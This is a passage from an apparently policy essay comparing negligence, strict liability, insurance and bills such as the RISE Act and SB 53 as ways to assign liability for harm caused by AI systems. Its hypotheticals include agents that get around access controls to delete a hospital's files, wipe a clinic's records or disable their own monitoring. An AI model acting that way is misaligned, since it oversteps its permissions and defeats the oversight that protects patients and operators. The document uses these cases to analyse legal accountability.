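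The same reasoning applies to a new AI agent that would cause $10 million of expected harm however careful its developer is. The developer expects to make $6 million from it. Under negligence, the developer releases the agent because it will owe nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $4 million on average by releasing it, so it holds the agent back. If the $6 million is all that society gains from the agent, holding it back is the right decision.

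Releases are seldom all or nothing, though. Suppose the agent would go to 100 hospitals, with $100,000 of expected harm at each. Twenty large hospitals would each bring the developer $200,000 and the other eighty only $25,000 each, for the same total of $6 million. Under strict liability the developer sells only to the twenty large hospitals, where it makes $4 million and expects to pay out $2 million, while under negligence it sells to all 100. The smaller release also gives people a chance to notice the problem before it reaches the other eighty hospitals.

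Shavell's drivers know roughly how dangerous driving is. A developer facing an undiscoverable hazard doesn't know the $10 million figure, and strict liability can't deter it from taking a risk it believes to be zero. But it may know how often new systems go wrong in ways nobody predicted. If one release in fifty has caused $500 million in unforeseen harm, the expected harm from the next one is $10 million, whatever form the harm takes. An optimistic developer will use a lower figure, and the first few systems of a new kind have no track record.

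Buyers can sometimes provide the restraint that negligence law doesn't. In another of Shavell's examples, diners bear the risk of food poisoning that remains when restaurants are careful. If they judge that risk correctly, they eat out the right amount. But buyers can't allow for a hazard that nobody knows about, so they will tend to underestimate the dangers of a new AI system. Under strict liability their mistake matters less, because the price includes the expected compensation. Shavell makes an exception for injuries that money can't repair, such as death.

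Strict liability can also distort the behaviour of victims. If drivers always pay, pedestrians have less financial reason to stay off dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. He later argued that the injurer's activity usually matters more, because people already have good reason to avoid being hurt, but he accepted that this is less true of damage to property. A patient in Ohio could hardly have reduced her exposure to an agent on the hospital's servers. Shavell's concern applies better to a company that lets an agent manage all its files because it expects full compensation for any loss.

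### Benefits the developer can't collect

Now suppose that society gains $15 million from the agent. The developer still makes only $6 million. The other $9 million is an externalised benefit, a gain to society that the developer can't collect as revenue, such as patients getting treatment sooner. Releasing the agent would leave society $5 million better off, but under strict liability the developer still holds it back.

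Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability is that it forces companies to pay for all the harm they do although they can't charge for all the good. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for foundation models than for narrower systems because foundation models are a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internet. According to *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, courts already tend to weigh costs against benefits, as negligence law does, when the benefit of a dangerous activity goes to the public. *Losee* fits that description, since the judge thought society must have its boilers.

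A release can bring outsiders losses as well as benefits. If the new agent mainly takes customers from an equally good rival, much of the developer's $6 million is the rival's loss, and society may gain far less than the developer does. Anyone who defends a negligence rule by citing benefits to outsiders has to show that the system in question produces them.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argued that when an activity also benefits outsiders, strict liability should be combined with a subsidy. He imagines a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm on each job and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefit. Ideally, its price would rise by the difference, $4,000. Under strict liability it rises by $5,000, so customers order too little blasting. Under negligence it doesn't rise at all, so they order too much. If the firm is strictly liable but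 receives a $1,000 subsidy for each job, its price rises by $4,000.

Without a subsidy, either rule can come closer to the right price. Strict liability makes the blasting firm's price $1,000 too high, while negligence makes it $4,000 too low. If the outside benefit were $4,000, strict liability would make the price $4,000 too high and negligence would make it $1,000 too low. Strict liability comes closer when outsiders gain less than half of what the victims lose. Negligence comes closer for the agent with $9 million of outside benefits and $10 million of expected harm.

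Weil also favours subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, for AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan doubts they would work, for two reasons. The right amount would be hard to set even for cars, and foundation models have a vast and unpredictable range of uses. A general subsidy also would not change a developer's decisions about particular features.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers are worth $10 million to users, earn the developer $500,000 and lead to $2 million of expected harm from people who misuse them. A strictly liable developer would make the chatbot refuse. A $100 million grant for developing AI wouldn't change that decision, because the developer would get the grant either way. The government would have to pay it at least $1.5 million specifically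 for answering those questions, and do the same for thousands of other features. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect any legislature to create such a scheme soon.

This objection is powerful where the developer knows which features are dangerous, but much weaker for undiscoverable hazards. A developer can't switch off dangerous behaviour it doesn't know about, so strict liability acts more like a general charge on releasing the system, which a general subsidy can offset. The developer might still hold back whole categories of features that seem likely to produce surprises, such as letting agents act without approval. Somebody would also still have to estimate the outside benefit. If officials paid the agent's developer $9 million when the true outside benefit was zero, the developer would release an agent that did more harm than good.

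### Can releasing a system be careless?

In his objection to negligence, Shavell assumes that courts judge only how carefully a company releases a system, not whether it should have released it. Weil makes the same assumption when he argues that negligence law "has no purchase" on unpredictable AI failures because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Shavell cites some support for the assumption in the *Restatement*, which observes that plaintiffs rarely claim a defendant's entire activity was negligent. He suggests this is because courts lack the information to decide how much of an activity is desirable.

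Ramakrishnan, who thinks that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, agrees that courts stay out of some decisions about activity levels. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier endangers a few more pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury call that negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks this is because society accepts such driving. It doesn't similarly accept the release of a potentially dangerous AI system on the ground that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Jurors are also unlikely to draw the economists' distinction between care and activity levels. Under California's standard instruction, they just decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

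If courts could judge releases accurately, negligence would work better than Shavell's model implies. They could apply the formula B < PL to the release itself, with B as the value society would lose if the developer held the agent back. With an expected harm (PL) of $10 million, releasing the agent would be careless if society gained $6 million from it, but reasonable if society gained $15 million.

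| Rule | If society gains $6 million | If society gains $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for society | No release | Release |
| Negligence, judging only precautions | Release | Release |
| Negligence, judging the release itself | No release | Release |
| Strict liability | No release | No release |
| Strict liability plus a subsidy equal to the outside benefit | No release | Release |

The subsidy gives the right result only if officials can estimate the outside benefit. A jury judging the release would have to estimate both the benefit and the danger, already knowing that the harm had happened. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may get this wrong, and that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early so that fear of litigation doesn't keep useful systems off the market.

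The best precedent for his view is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997. In 2004 doctors diagnosed her with pulmonary hypertension, and she died within a month. The FDA had approved Redux in 1996, and the drug's label carried a prominent warning about that disease. Wyeth withdrew the drug in September 1997, after reports linked it to heart-valve damage.

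Lance's mother argued that Redux was too dangerous for anyone, so no warning would have been enough and Wyeth should never have sold it. She did not claim that the warning Wyeth gave was inadequate. Wyeth answered that Pennsylvania law allowed people to sue over a prescription drug only if it was impure or its warnings were inadequate. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case.

The Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument. Justice Saylor wrote that a manufacturer's duty of care ranges from warning people, to warning them more strongly, to not selling the product at all. A company breaches that duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anybody to take. The court held that the claim was legally possible but didn't decide whether Redux was that dangerous. A dissenting justice accused the majority of inventing a new kind of claim against drug companies.

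*Lance* shows that a court can treat the decision to sell as the negligent act, so Weil's claim is too broad. But the case would do little to help a victim of an undiscoverable hazard. Wyeth's duty depended on what it knew or should have known, and its own label named the disease that killed Lance. The drug also allegedly had no proper use for anyone. A purchasing agent that worked well for most hospitals and disrupted one would be a much harder case.

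Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone*, in which a woman hit by a cricket ball sued the club. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. But the club won because the risk was tiny. His remark therefore supports liability for continuing an activity known to be substantially dangerous, but nobody can know this about an undiscoverable hazard beforehand.

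The developer's knowledge therefore matters more than whether a court calls the release an activity or a lack of care. If tests showed that the agent sometimes ignored its instructions and the developer couldn't fix the problem, a jury could find that it should have waited. If the developer had no reason to suspect a problem, releasing the agent wasn't careless, and the first victim gets nothing. Weil is right about the outcome in that case, but the claim fails because the developer had no notice of the risk, rather than because the victim can't identify a precaution it should have taken.

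Many cases will fall in between, because developers know that new systems tend to behave in unexpected ways. A plaintiff in such a case may do better to argue that the release was too large. The developer could have started with five hospitals instead of a hundred, and it could have seen the value of doing so without knowing how the agent would fail. A court can identify starting small as a reasonable precaution even when science can't predict the agent's behaviour. But if the developer does start small, patients harmed at those five hospitals still bear their own losses.

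### What liability has done to research and safety

The argument about externalised benefits matters most if liability stops companies from developing useful things. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle AI innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Evidence from other industries on whether liability stifles innovation is mixed.

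*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers' product liability costs in the 1980s with how intensively they did research. Higher liability costs went with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs increased research intensity by 15%. Having to pay for injuries gives a company a reason to invent safer products, and in most of these firms that seems to have outweighed the discouraging effect of the expense.

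The study compared different companies at roughly the same time, so it can't fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between them. For example, firms with complicated products may both do more research and face more lawsuits. But other evidence is consistent with its finding. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that patenting of medical devices fell when American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, apparently because doctors who worried less about being sued had less demand for safer equipment.

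Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found the opposite effect in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Women with silicone breast implants similarly sued the suppliers of the silicone. Fearing similar lawsuits, other suppliers began to withdraw their materials from implant makers of all kinds, including those that made neither jaw nor breast implants.

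Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before then, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Implant patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. This makes it unlikely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants.

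In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the injuries those devices would have caused, so their estimate doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good overall.

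They suggest that something similar could happen in AI. A foundation-model developer might, for example, earn 2% of its revenue from medical start-ups that build products on its model. If patients could sue the developer whenever a start-up went bankrupt, it might stop selling to medical companies. Its own research would barely suffer, just as polymer patenting, even by DuPont, did not decline significantly. The start-ups would suffer most, which gives some support to Frazier's concern about small companies.

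DuPont, however, supplied a raw material and didn't design the jaw implants. If a medical chatbot invents a dose, the fault may lie in the foundation model itself, and exempting its developer would protect the company best able to fix it. DuPont's position is closer to that of the original developer in Ramakrishnan's example, where a university copies a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. The DuPont suits also involved great uncertainty about who would have to pay. The study measured what suppliers did when they feared such lawsuits, not what happens when a legislature replaces negligence with clearly defined strict liability.

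A more recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), followed leading medical device firms over time. After lawsuits about one category of device, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. They didn't cut back in other categories, and their patenting didn't slow. A wave of lawsuits about chatbots and suicide might therefore make companies more cautious about companion apps without affecting their coding agents.

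None of these studies compares negligence with liability regardless of fault. Studies of workplace accidents come closer. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced negligence suits against employers with workers' compensation, which gives injured workers a limited payment without requiring them to prove fault. James Chelius (1976), in *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after the change. Price Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose.

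The difference may be due to who controlled the danger. A factory owner could put guards on the machines. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms, mostly out of a supervisor's sight, and mining companies paid them by the ton. Once the law guaranteed some compensation, miners had less financial reason to slow down for safety, and the owners may have found it cheaper to pay claims than to supervise every miner.

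A developer that runs a model on its own computers is much like the factory owner, so making it pay for harm should improve safety. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the mine owner, because other people decide how to use the model. The comparison can't settle what happens with first failures, since everyone already knew that machines crushed hands and mine roofs fell in. Workers' compensation also limits what the victim receives, unlike ordinary strict liability.

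### When the developer can't pay

Strict liability keeps a dangerous system off the market only if the developer can pay for the harm. The $10 million of expected harm from the AI agent might come from a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster. If the developer is worth only $400 million, it can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay $4 million. That is less than the $6 million it would make, so it releases the agent even under strict liability.

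The largest AI companies could survive a $1 billion disaster, but some of the harms people fear from AI would bankrupt any company. Ramakrishnan considers a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion but is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release.

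Negligence gives a developer a reason to choose the safer release. If that release causes a disaster, a jury may decide that the developer took reasonable care, and the company would survive. It probably wouldn't survive a disaster caused by the riskier release. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can therefore tell the chief executive that following the best safety practices may save the company. They couldn't say that if the company had to pay however careful it had been.

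Another of his examples shows the strength and limits of this argument. A developer with assets of $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs in the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
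| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one because it never expects to pay more than $5 billion of the $200 billion.

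Negligence does better if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer then pays $50 million for that programme and owes nothing after a catastrophe, so it spends less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would rather spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. No liability rule could make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme in this example, because it expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own numbers the incentive is never large enough to make it do so.

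Negligence also loses its advantage if nobody could have foreseen the hazard. The developer will then owe nothing after either release, so fear of a negligence verdict gives it no reason to prefer the smaller one. Ramakrishnan's argument works best for dangers that developers already take seriously, such as models that help people make pathogens. It works for an unknown danger only if juries would fault a company for releasing a poorly understood system too widely.

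### Making smaller accidents pay for larger ones

Weil agrees that ordinary compensation can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. In his 2024 article on catastrophic risk, he proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, in cases over smaller accidents that happen first. If an accident reveals that the developer risked something far worse, the court would make the developer pay for that risk too.

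A developer worth $100 billion might release a system that has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. But the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so it expects to pay only $100 million for the catastrophe and has no financial reason to prevent the other $900 million of expected harm. A court can correct this by adding $9 billion of punitive damages if the smaller accident happens. Because that accident has a 10% chance of happening, the developer now expects to pay the missing $900 million.

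Courts can't do this under existing American law. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in this example is 180 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts have the power to drop the malice requirement and to count harm that never happened, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. Either would still face the constitutional limit.

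His proposal also depends on strict liability, or at least on courts finding the developer at fault for the smaller accident. If that accident is a free failure, the court awards no compensation and so has nothing to add punitive damages to. The size of the award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $900 million rather than $9 billion.

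Another objection is that developers may prevent the small accidents but not the catastrophe. Suppose the developer could spend either $10 million on a patch that eliminates the $50 million accident but does nothing about the catastrophe, or $300 million on a deeper fix that halves the chance of both.

| What the developer does | Its expected total cost, with a $9 billion award after the smaller accident | Expected total cost to society |
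|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,005 million | $1,005 million |
| Patch | $110 million | $1,010 million |
| Deeper fix | $802.5 million | $802.5 million |

The deeper fix is best for society, but the developer chooses the patch. It then has little reason to make the deeper fix as well, which would cost it another $250 million overall. The patch may even make matters worse, because it leaves the underlying problem in place while preventing a small accident that could have alerted the whole industry to it.

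Weil has acknowledged this danger and proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. In this example, the cheapest way is the patch, which does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the court would award no punitive damages. The developer would then have no reason to buy a patch that costs more than it saves society. But it would also have no reason to make the deeper fix, since doing nothing would cost it $105 million and the deeper fix would cost it $352.5 million.

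The proposal therefore works only when the small accident and the catastrophe have a common cause, and the developer can't cheaply prevent the accident without also reducing the risk of catastrophe. An agent that gets around its access controls to delete a hospital's files might be a good example, if a more capable version could get around similar controls to attack a power grid. A court could learn almost nothing about that risk from a chatbot that gives a toddler's parents the wrong dose of a medicine. Courts would need technical experts to say which accidents share a cause with a possible catastrophe, and for a new kind of system the experts may disagree.

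Weil also concedes that his approach won't deter much if developers expect few small accidents before a large one. If the first failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. He would add compulsory insurance, partly so that developers have to persuade an insurer before training or releasing a dangerous system.

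## Rules between a free failure and full strict liability

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed many rules between a free failure and full strict liability. Some keep the duty of reasonable care but change who must prove what. Others excuse developers that publish information or submit to inspection. Still others make developers pay even when they are not at fault, but only up to a limit.

Three earlier examples are useful for testing each rule: the coding agent that wiped a clinic's records (a known hazard), the medical assistant that recommended an adult dose for a toddler (a discoverable hazard), and the purchasing agents that together stopped a hospital's supplies (an undiscoverable hazard).

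### Making carelessness easier to prove

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone had done wrong, but the court held that he didn't need to, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

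American courts use two versions of res ipsa loquitur. In the older one, the victim must show that something under the defendant's exclusive control injured her. In the newer one, she must show that this type of accident ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks the older version is of little use for AI, because control doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The newer version does better, but it relies on experience, and nobody knows how often a carefully built agent of a new kind goes wrong.

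He therefore proposes a malfunction rule for negligence cases, borrowed from product liability, where many states let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. If a plaintiff proved that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, her case would go to the jury, which could find for her without other evidence of carelessness. Courts could count behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong when done by a person, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or bystanders. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide would meet both tests.

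Part of his reason is that even plaintiffs with all the right documents may struggle to find expert witnesses willing to explain them to a jury. Several employees of METR, for example, used to work at leading AI companies, and independent testers need those companies' permission to examine their models.

The toddler's parents would benefit most from this rule, since anyone can see that the assistant malfunctioned. The clinic's patients could also reach a jury without first finding the testers' report. The hospital would have more trouble, because each purchasing agent may have acted as a sensible buyer would, and only the combination was harmful. Even if the hospital reached a jury, the jury could still find against it. A developer would probably still get a free failure if it showed that no test could have revealed the problem.

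The malfunction rule could still lead developers to test more. In the earlier example, the developer skipped a $2 million test because q, the chance that a court would fault it, was only 0.36. If the rule means that the victim no longer has to discover that such a test was possible, q rises to 0.6 and the developer runs the test.

#### Reversing the burden of proof

A court or legislature could go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. Normally a plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, but under this rule the developer would lose. The California court shifted the burden of proof to the motel without a lifeguard, though on causation rather than care. *Feldman* shifted it to a drug company on the company's knowledge of side effects, and the EU directive's presumptions shift it to the defendant on defects.

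The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that developers hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) justifies strict liability in a summary of its bill on catastrophic harm by calling proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies. The institute adds in the findings of a separate model bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that these companies have almost exclusive access to training data and test results. But if the problem is that victims can't see the evidence, making the developer produce it is a more direct remedy, and it leaves a careful developer with a defence.

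Reversing the burden of proof would also give developers more reason to keep records, because gaps in their files would hurt their own case, whereas under ordinary negligence they usually hurt the victim's. The makers of the coding agent and the medical assistant would almost certainly pay. The maker of the purchasing agent would have to prove that no reasonable test could have revealed the clash, which is difficult because the hospital can always suggest another test. Some developers would therefore pay for undiscoverable hazards because they couldn't prove that no reasonable test would have found them. Defenders of negligence would object that this amounts to strict liability, and for new hazards they would often be right.

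### Protection in return for inspection or disclosure

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

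Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers might pick the most lenient one, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. He wants to encourage work such as monitoring for illicit requests, making models harder to trick, and researching how to control them, so certification could uncover some hazards before anyone gets hurt.

None of the three test cases involves misuse, so ordinary law would apply to all of them. The protection would matter in a case like the Florida State University shooting, where OpenAI would describe the gunman's use of ChatGPT as misuse and the widow would reply that the chatbot encouraged him. A certified developer would have a strong incentive to blame the user for a failure. If a court agreed, the victim could lose her claim against the developer even if the danger was foreseeable. She could still sue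 the user, but he may be dead, in prison or unable to pay.

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball considers a different compromise, in which companies or a standards body would define best practice and any company that followed it would be safe from liability. This rule conflicts with *The T.J. Hooper*, where Judge Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. It would particularly protect companies from liability for first failures, since best practice rarely includes a test for something nobody has seen go wrong. Ball expects such definitions to erode.

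Ball also suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and their business customers. A reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that this leaves a gap, because an injured bystander has no contract with anyone. Ball says the contracts could provide for bystanders, but the Ohio patient would have had no part in negotiating the one that covered her.

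#### The RISE Act

Two bills would have given developers much broader protection in return for publishing information. The U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of its known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

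Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill in June 2025, denied in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that it creates "blanket immunity". She is right, since the bill wouldn't protect a developer whose medical assistant directly advised the toddler's parents. But if a doctor used the assistant, the developer would be immune even though an afternoon of testing would have revealed the problem. The parents could sue the doctor, who should have noticed an adult dose. But a subtler error might fool a careful doctor, and then the patient would bear the loss.

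The bill's definition of an error makes this protection rather odd. It covers false or incomplete outputs that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", as well as failures to perform a task the product claims to perform. For false outputs, the immunity therefore applies to foreseeable errors, which are the ones negligence law might otherwise make the developer pay for. A false output whose danger nobody could foresee seems to fall outside the immunity unless it also counts as a failure to perform, but negligence law excuses it anyway.

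The developer would have 30 days to update its documentation after discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose it discovers one on 1 March and updates the documentation on 31 March. Unless the developer was reckless, a patient injured on 20 March couldn't recover from it, even though it already knew of the danger. If the developer missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later injuries caused by the missing update. If it never discovered the problem, the 30 days would never begin. The bill requires the model's description to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which puts some pressure on developers to test, but a company could meet that requirement without looking for anything its competitors had overlooked.

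PolicySoup's tracking page still listed the RISE Act of 2025 in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

#### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters. These include cases where a frontier model helps someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acts on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person, and the result is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The developer would owe nothing if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model.

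This protection goes further than a free failure because it applies whether or not the danger was known. A developer that carelessly released a model with a known flaw would be immune unless a court found the developer reckless, and it could be immune again after a second disaster. The published documents would protect a developer much as a "Bad Dog" sign protects a dog owner in Florida.

The threshold is strange because ordinary negligence law applies if an agent attacks a power network and seriously injures 99 people, but if it seriously injures 100, all of them may lose their claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill does the opposite and makes developers strictly liable for disasters of about this size.

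A developer could even skip the publication requirements if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between its new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The word "reasonably" prevents it from relying on wilful blindness. But unexpected behaviour is likely to appear in new versions, and the exception would apply just when a developer believed, perhaps wrongly, that nothing material had changed.

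Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill missed several committee deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois instead chose disclosure without immunity. The governor signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires annual outside audits from 2028 but doesn't let injured people sue over violations (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Amendments made clear that it creates no civil liability (WTTW News, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Victims must still use ordinary tort law, though an audit might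 give them useful evidence.

### Removing excuses and giving notice

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. But California Civil Code section 1714.46, which contains the ban, expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. AB 316 therefore wouldn't change the result in any of the three test cases unless a developer had planned to blame the agent itself.

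The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would do much more. It would let injured people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. In a design case, a jury could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

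Foreseeability would still matter for design and warnings. A plaintiff suing over a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. But even a developer that had "exercised all possible care" would be strictly liable for a defective condition. The clause on defective conditions requires only that the product's use or misuse be foreseeable, and doesn't mention whether anyone could have discovered the danger.

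The clause's wording could make the purchasing agent's developer pay, but a court could still excuse the developer. Section 402A of the *Restatement* used the same words about "all possible care", and courts in New Jersey and California still excused makers who failed to warn of unknowable dangers. If Congress wants to end free failures, it should state that a lack of scientific knowledge is no defence.

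The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier accidents. Developers could fairly object that they had no advance notice of the rule when those accidents happened. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, listed no progress on the bill beyond its introduction in June 2026. The bill faces the same January deadline as the RISE Act.

#### One company's report, another company's notice

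California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure rather than compensation. LawAI, a research institute, quotes SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, contrasting the bill's focus on transparency with his earlier bill's focus on liability. Both statutes make leading developers publish their safety protocols, so a plaintiff can compare what a developer did with what it promised.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. California generally allows 15 days after discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. In California, reportable incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

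These reports could help determine what other developers should have known. Suppose a company reports that its agent disabled its own monitoring in March 2027 and injured someone. If a rival's agent does the same thing a year later, the victim can argue that an expert developer would have learned of the first incident and checked for the problem. The rival's accident should not count as a free failure, even though the first company's might.

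The argument works only if the rival could have found out about the March incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and officials publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A rival whose agent failed in November 2027 might have had no way of learning about the incident. By February 2028, it could have read the new summary. Even then, the summary's level of detail could decide the case, as with the exploding lamp and the cyanide bath. The wording "an agent interfered with monitoring" would give much better notice than "one loss-of-control incident".

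CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that collects aviation safety reports from pilots and others. The database would mainly give insurers data on losses. If developers could also read the entries, it would be much harder for them to claim that they hadn't heard about a failure elsewhere. A developer might respond by investigating its own incidents less thoroughly, so the reporting duty has to cover incidents it should have discovered as well as those it did.

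### Capped strict liability with compulsory insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows that a legislature can arrange compensation before the first disaster. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a serious accident could cost far more than the companies were worth, and at first no insurer would cover the plants. Congress required the operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get, then about $60 million. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, describes how this requirement led insurers to pool their money. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total. The first serious accident at an American commercial reactor happened 22 years later, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

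The original Price-Anderson Act settled who would fund compensation for nuclear accidents, but state law still decided whether victims had to prove carelessness. In 1966 Congress made operators give up the defence that they had not been careless, but only for accidents that regulators declared extraordinary. Regulators later decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. An AI statute that copied only the Act's insurance provisions could still allow free failures, because an insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable.

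Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls for a statute giving frontier AI developers limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. "Limited" means that liability is capped, and "strict" means that victims would not have to prove fault. "Exclusive" means that nobody else in the supply chain pays, so victims would know whom to sue.

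Exclusive liability addresses a complaint in the findings of the Future of Life Institute (2026) bill that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. But a hospital that carelessly gave an agent control of its ventilators would also escape liability if the result was a catastrophe. The AI LEAD Act takes nearly the opposite approach and allows victims to recover from the company that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent.

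#### What insurance could add

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines the insurance in more detail. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the subject, but he acknowledges that a mandate could go badly. If the law required about $100 million of cover for many kinds of accident, he expects insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

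He would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with cover of around $2 billion or more. They could not insure through their own subsidiaries. Because he doubts that the market would offer much above $500 million, he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. A strict-liability rule and a cap would fit this scheme, though the insurance requirement could exist without a cap.

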